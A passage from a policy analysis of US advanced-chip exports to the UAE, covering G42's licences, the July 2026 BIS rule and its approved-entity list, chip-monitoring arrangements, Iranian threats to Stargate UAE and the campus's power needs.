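Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, had the last of these in mind when they warned against relying on the Gulf for AI. Their argument holds even if the UAE cannot train a frontier model, because the buildings stand on Emirati soil, where the state controls the power supply and can send in the police. But if the UAE seized the machines, it would probably lose access to future chips, so the threat would be hard to use more than once.

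The Trump administration has given the most direct answer to the argument that the chips could be diverted. In 2025 David Sacks said that people talk about these chips as if they would fit in a briefcase, but that they come in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and an inspector can count them. This is a fair reply to concerns about smuggling from a large, known site, but it does not address remote access, because a Chinese customer could use the chips without moving them.

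Sacks's broader reply is that the United States needs partners to compete. According to a G42 press release (2026), Sacks called the UAE and G42 a critical partner at Davos in January 2026. Xiao similarly told Bloomberg that if the United States and its allies paused, others would not. The UAE Embassy presents the partnership itself as the safeguard, calling it "a new global benchmark for securing AI models, semiconductors and data". The critics and the administration both assume that the chips are valuable to whoever controls them, but they disagree about whether American supervision will work.

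### If the American partners left

One test of how much capability has been transferred is what the UAE would keep if its foreign partners left. If OpenAI and Oracle withdrew for commercial reasons but Washington still allowed chip exports, G42 would have the buildings, any processors it had bought and a workforce that knows how to build more data centers, though it might need another approved operator. Core42's staff could probably do part of the work, but they have not yet shown publicly that they can run a gigawatt cluster on their own.

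The services would suffer more. ADNOC, Mubadala and the government would lose OpenAI's models and have to move to a competitor or to open models such as K2 Horizon. Artificial Analysis scores K2 Horizon far below the best American systems. A weaker model may be good enough to check a food-import form against a list of rules, but Mubadala would notice the difference when using one for advice on a multibillion-dollar investment.

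A break with Washington would be worse, because G42 might lose repairs and software updates for its existing chips as well as access to new ones. K2 Horizon would still work, because its weights are public and its licence does not depend on an American supplier. Emirati researchers would also have the code and data to train a successor, but they would have to do it on ageing machines. China might offer replacements, as CSIS assumes, but engineers would then have to adapt their software to different hardware.

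The UAE's AI workforce is harder to count than its chips. Some of the K2 institute's researchers work in California and Paris, and a political break could separate them from their colleagues in Abu Dhabi. Many of the engineers in the UAE are foreigners who take their knowledge with them when they leave. The UAE can reduce that risk by training Emiratis and giving foreign specialists reasons to stay. Neither the 2025 announcements nor the four OpenAI agreements set a target for how many Emirati engineers should be able to run such a cluster, or by when.

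## Who controls the chips, and what has been built

Washington had to decide who could receive the chips before the buildings in Abu Dhabi could be filled, and it approved American companies first. In October 2025 BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American operators of sites in the UAE, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). G42 received no licence. The approvals came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching sum in the United States, and the timing of further permits depended partly on progress on those plans.

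G42 received approval for up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 MW. That is about a third of the first phase of Stargate UAE and 1.4% of a full 5 GW campus.

G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, which it described as "being built by G42 for OpenAI". This makes it more likely that G42's own chips will serve an American tenant. The other 130 MW of the first phase would need either a further approval for G42 or chips that American companies import.

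Delivery took another six months. On 8 May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The UAE Embassy does not say how many chips arrived or who received them. In a speech that month, Al Otaiba mentioned the delivery right after discussing the November approval, which suggests that the chips were G42's.

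### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS changed how US export law treats the UAE through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. US export law sorts countries into groups, and the UAE had been in two, D:3 and D:4, that restrict exports because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. BIS removed it from both and added it to group A:5, which also includes India, South Korea and several European countries. The UAE can now receive many sensitive goods with fewer individual licences.

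Advanced chips are the main exception. BIS does not currently enforce its general licence requirement for these chips on exports to other A:5 countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in China or another restricted place. It kept the requirement for the UAE, although the UAE is also in this group of close partners. Exporters to the UAE still need a licence unless the company receiving the chips and every end user are on a list of approved entities, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

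The list has three parts:

| Approved entities | What they can receive without an individual licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Advanced chips, and other sensitive goods under an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization | No expiry date; excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Advanced chips only | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
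| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Advanced chips, and other sensitive goods under the same exemption | No expiry date |

The list sets no limit on quantity, and the rule does not include the draft deal's figure of 500,000 chips a year. Because OpenAI and Oracle are on the list, they can bring chips into Stargate UAE whether or not G42 keeps its status. The condition applies to recipients and end users, so G42 could apparently keep paying for chips that Oracle receives.

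The licence requirement also covers transfers within the UAE. G42 would need American permission to transfer processors it owns to an Emirati start-up that is not on the list. As a state-owned company, ADNOC falls outside the exemption for government agencies. It can use AI that approved companies run, but it would need a licence or its own place on the list to receive chips itself. Companies can apply for a place, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

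BIS has promised to review applications involving MGX "favorably". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this promise is not an authorisation, so MGX's transactions still need individual review.

Government agencies have the best terms on the Emirati side. A ministry's permission to import chips for its own use has no expiry date, and the rule does not require an American company to operate them. This is the clearest legal route to computing that Emiratis both own and run, but it excludes contractors. A ministry that wanted G42 to receive and run the machines would have to rely on G42's own approval, which lasts only until April.

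### The April 2027 deadline

BIS explains in the rule that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS does not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, setting up an American parent company or selling a majority of the shares. The note beneath the list is stricter, because the approval lapses automatically unless BIS gives notice. G42 would be wise to get that notice even if it becomes a U.S. company.

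In July 2026 Al Bayan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by September G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. A new US-based company was another option. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions.

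These options would affect Emirati capability very differently. If BIS accepted an American holding company with mostly Emirati shareholders, Abu Dhabi would keep the profits and much of the influence. A majority sale would give American owners control over G42's investments, its choice of customers and how it uses its engineers' knowledge. The UAE would secure its chips but lose control of the company it had chosen to build its AI industry. Renewal without a change of ownership would be best for the UAE, though G42 would still depend on the US government's next decision.

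If the approval lapsed, G42 would need individual licences for new chips, which would make a large campus hard to plan.

The American companies' approvals rest on the same rule as G42's. BIS issued that rule without asking for public comment, put it into effect the same day, and could change it just as quickly. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership is the only solution G42 would not have to renew.

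Congress could also tighten the controls by passing one of the pending chip bills, and a law would be harder for a president to reverse. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* ties the administration's favourable treatment of the UAE to an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejected any such link at a congressional hearing, according to TNW.

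### What American officials can see

An approved list is useful only if somebody checks who is using the chips. The know-your-customer checks in the May 2025 agreement do part of this, but G42 had accepted outside supervision before then. Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the two companies developed in consultation with both governments. According to the UAE Embassy, it sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. According to TNW, it also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, so an American investor in G42 also became one of its supervisors.

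G42 keeps its regulated American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it controls who can enter the site and log in to the machines, screens staff, keeps continuous logs, and separates the environment from other systems. The environment also includes the regular audits that Al Otaiba promised in 2025. By April 2026 the State Department considered the environment operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

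In February 2026 G42 announced a further system, the "common operating picture", meant to show American officials where the company's chips are and who uses them. It would verify each chip's location and physical control, and use cryptography to track the tokens the clusters process. Helberg called it a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In April G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to the State Department. The UAE Embassy now describes it as a pilot, so it is too early to count on it as a finished safeguard.

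If it works as G42 intends, the system should be good at detecting chips that leave the site, and it should also detect unauthorised users. A Chinese company that rents computing power through a properly registered front company would be harder to catch, because the system would record an approved customer. Finding the real owner would depend on the know-your-customer checks.

Token counts could show a sudden increase in a customer's use, but not what the customer was doing. Officials would need to see the content of the work or question the customer to find that out. An employee with permission to handle model weights might also copy them unnoticed. The access logs in the Regulated Technology Environment are the main way to detect such copying.

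Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 uses and owns. If Oracle or OpenAI owns the processors in Stargate UAE, the common operating picture may not cover them. In that case, Washington would rely on the companies' own compliance, and the system would monitor Emirati-owned computing more closely than American-owned computing in the same country.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the safeguards are. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not set them out. In his memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman urged the department to publish them. G42's announcement of the common operating picture also leaves open which officials would see the data, how quickly they would get it and what would happen after a violation. Some Trump administration officials thought the May 2025 accord lacked detailed enough security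 conditions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

American officials can refuse the next chip shipment if they dislike what monitoring shows, though monitoring does not let them run G42's machines. This gives G42 a strong reason to turn away customers they might object to. G42 hopes other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI and mineral supply chains, will adopt the monitoring system. The company would then have some expertise to offer abroad in supervising chips on Washington's behalf.

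### War and the redesign

The Iran war began in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged Amazon's two data centres in the UAE and hit another in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. It included a map marking where the site was supposed to be, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two of Reuters' sources said the map had the right place.

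The South China Morning Post reported that Al Otaiba promised in May to "harden what needs hardening". By September, four of Reuters' sources expected the campus to be spread across the country, and officials were also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. The air defences would include interceptors and electronic jamming. For the most sensitive data, including the military's, officials were considering sites inside mountains, which the UAE has in the north and north-east.

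G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. OpenAI reported "good progress". Both statements are compatible with the sources' account, because two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at its present site with more protection and only the later phases to move. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the schedule and cost. It put the cost of Stargate UAE alone at $30 billion.

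Spreading the campus out would make it less attractive for training very large models, because that work is easiest when the chips are close together. Distance between chips matters much less for inference, the work the Gulf is most likely to get. Several smaller sites could suit the UAE, because each could have a different owner or operator. A mountain site for military data would be an obvious place for a government agency to use its right to import chips without a licence. Emirati control over computing may therefore grow first in defence, outside the commercial campus.

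### Construction and power

The first 200 MW had apparently not opened by mid-November 2026. In May, Al Otaiba said they would come online "very soon", but on 17 November a company press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year". The UAE Embassy's figure of 500 MW for the whole campus in 2026 looks even less likely, because it would require another 300 MW by the end of December.

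Opening the first phase would not show that G42 can keep adding 200 to 500 MW every quarter, as Xiao has planned. At Soliman's ratio, that would take between 400,000 and 1 million chips a year. One million is double the annual maximum in the draft deal. The July rule would allow that many, but Nvidia would have to supply the chips and somebody would have to pay for them.

The power supply would have to grow as well. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). On that basis, Stargate UAE would add about 5% to national demand, and its first 200 MW about 1%, so the grid should be able to handle the first phase. But at Xiao's pace, the campus would add 4 to 10% of today's demand every year. Running all 5 GW continuously would take about 44 terawatt-hours a year,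 roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The UAE would have to build much of that supply while protecting it from attack.
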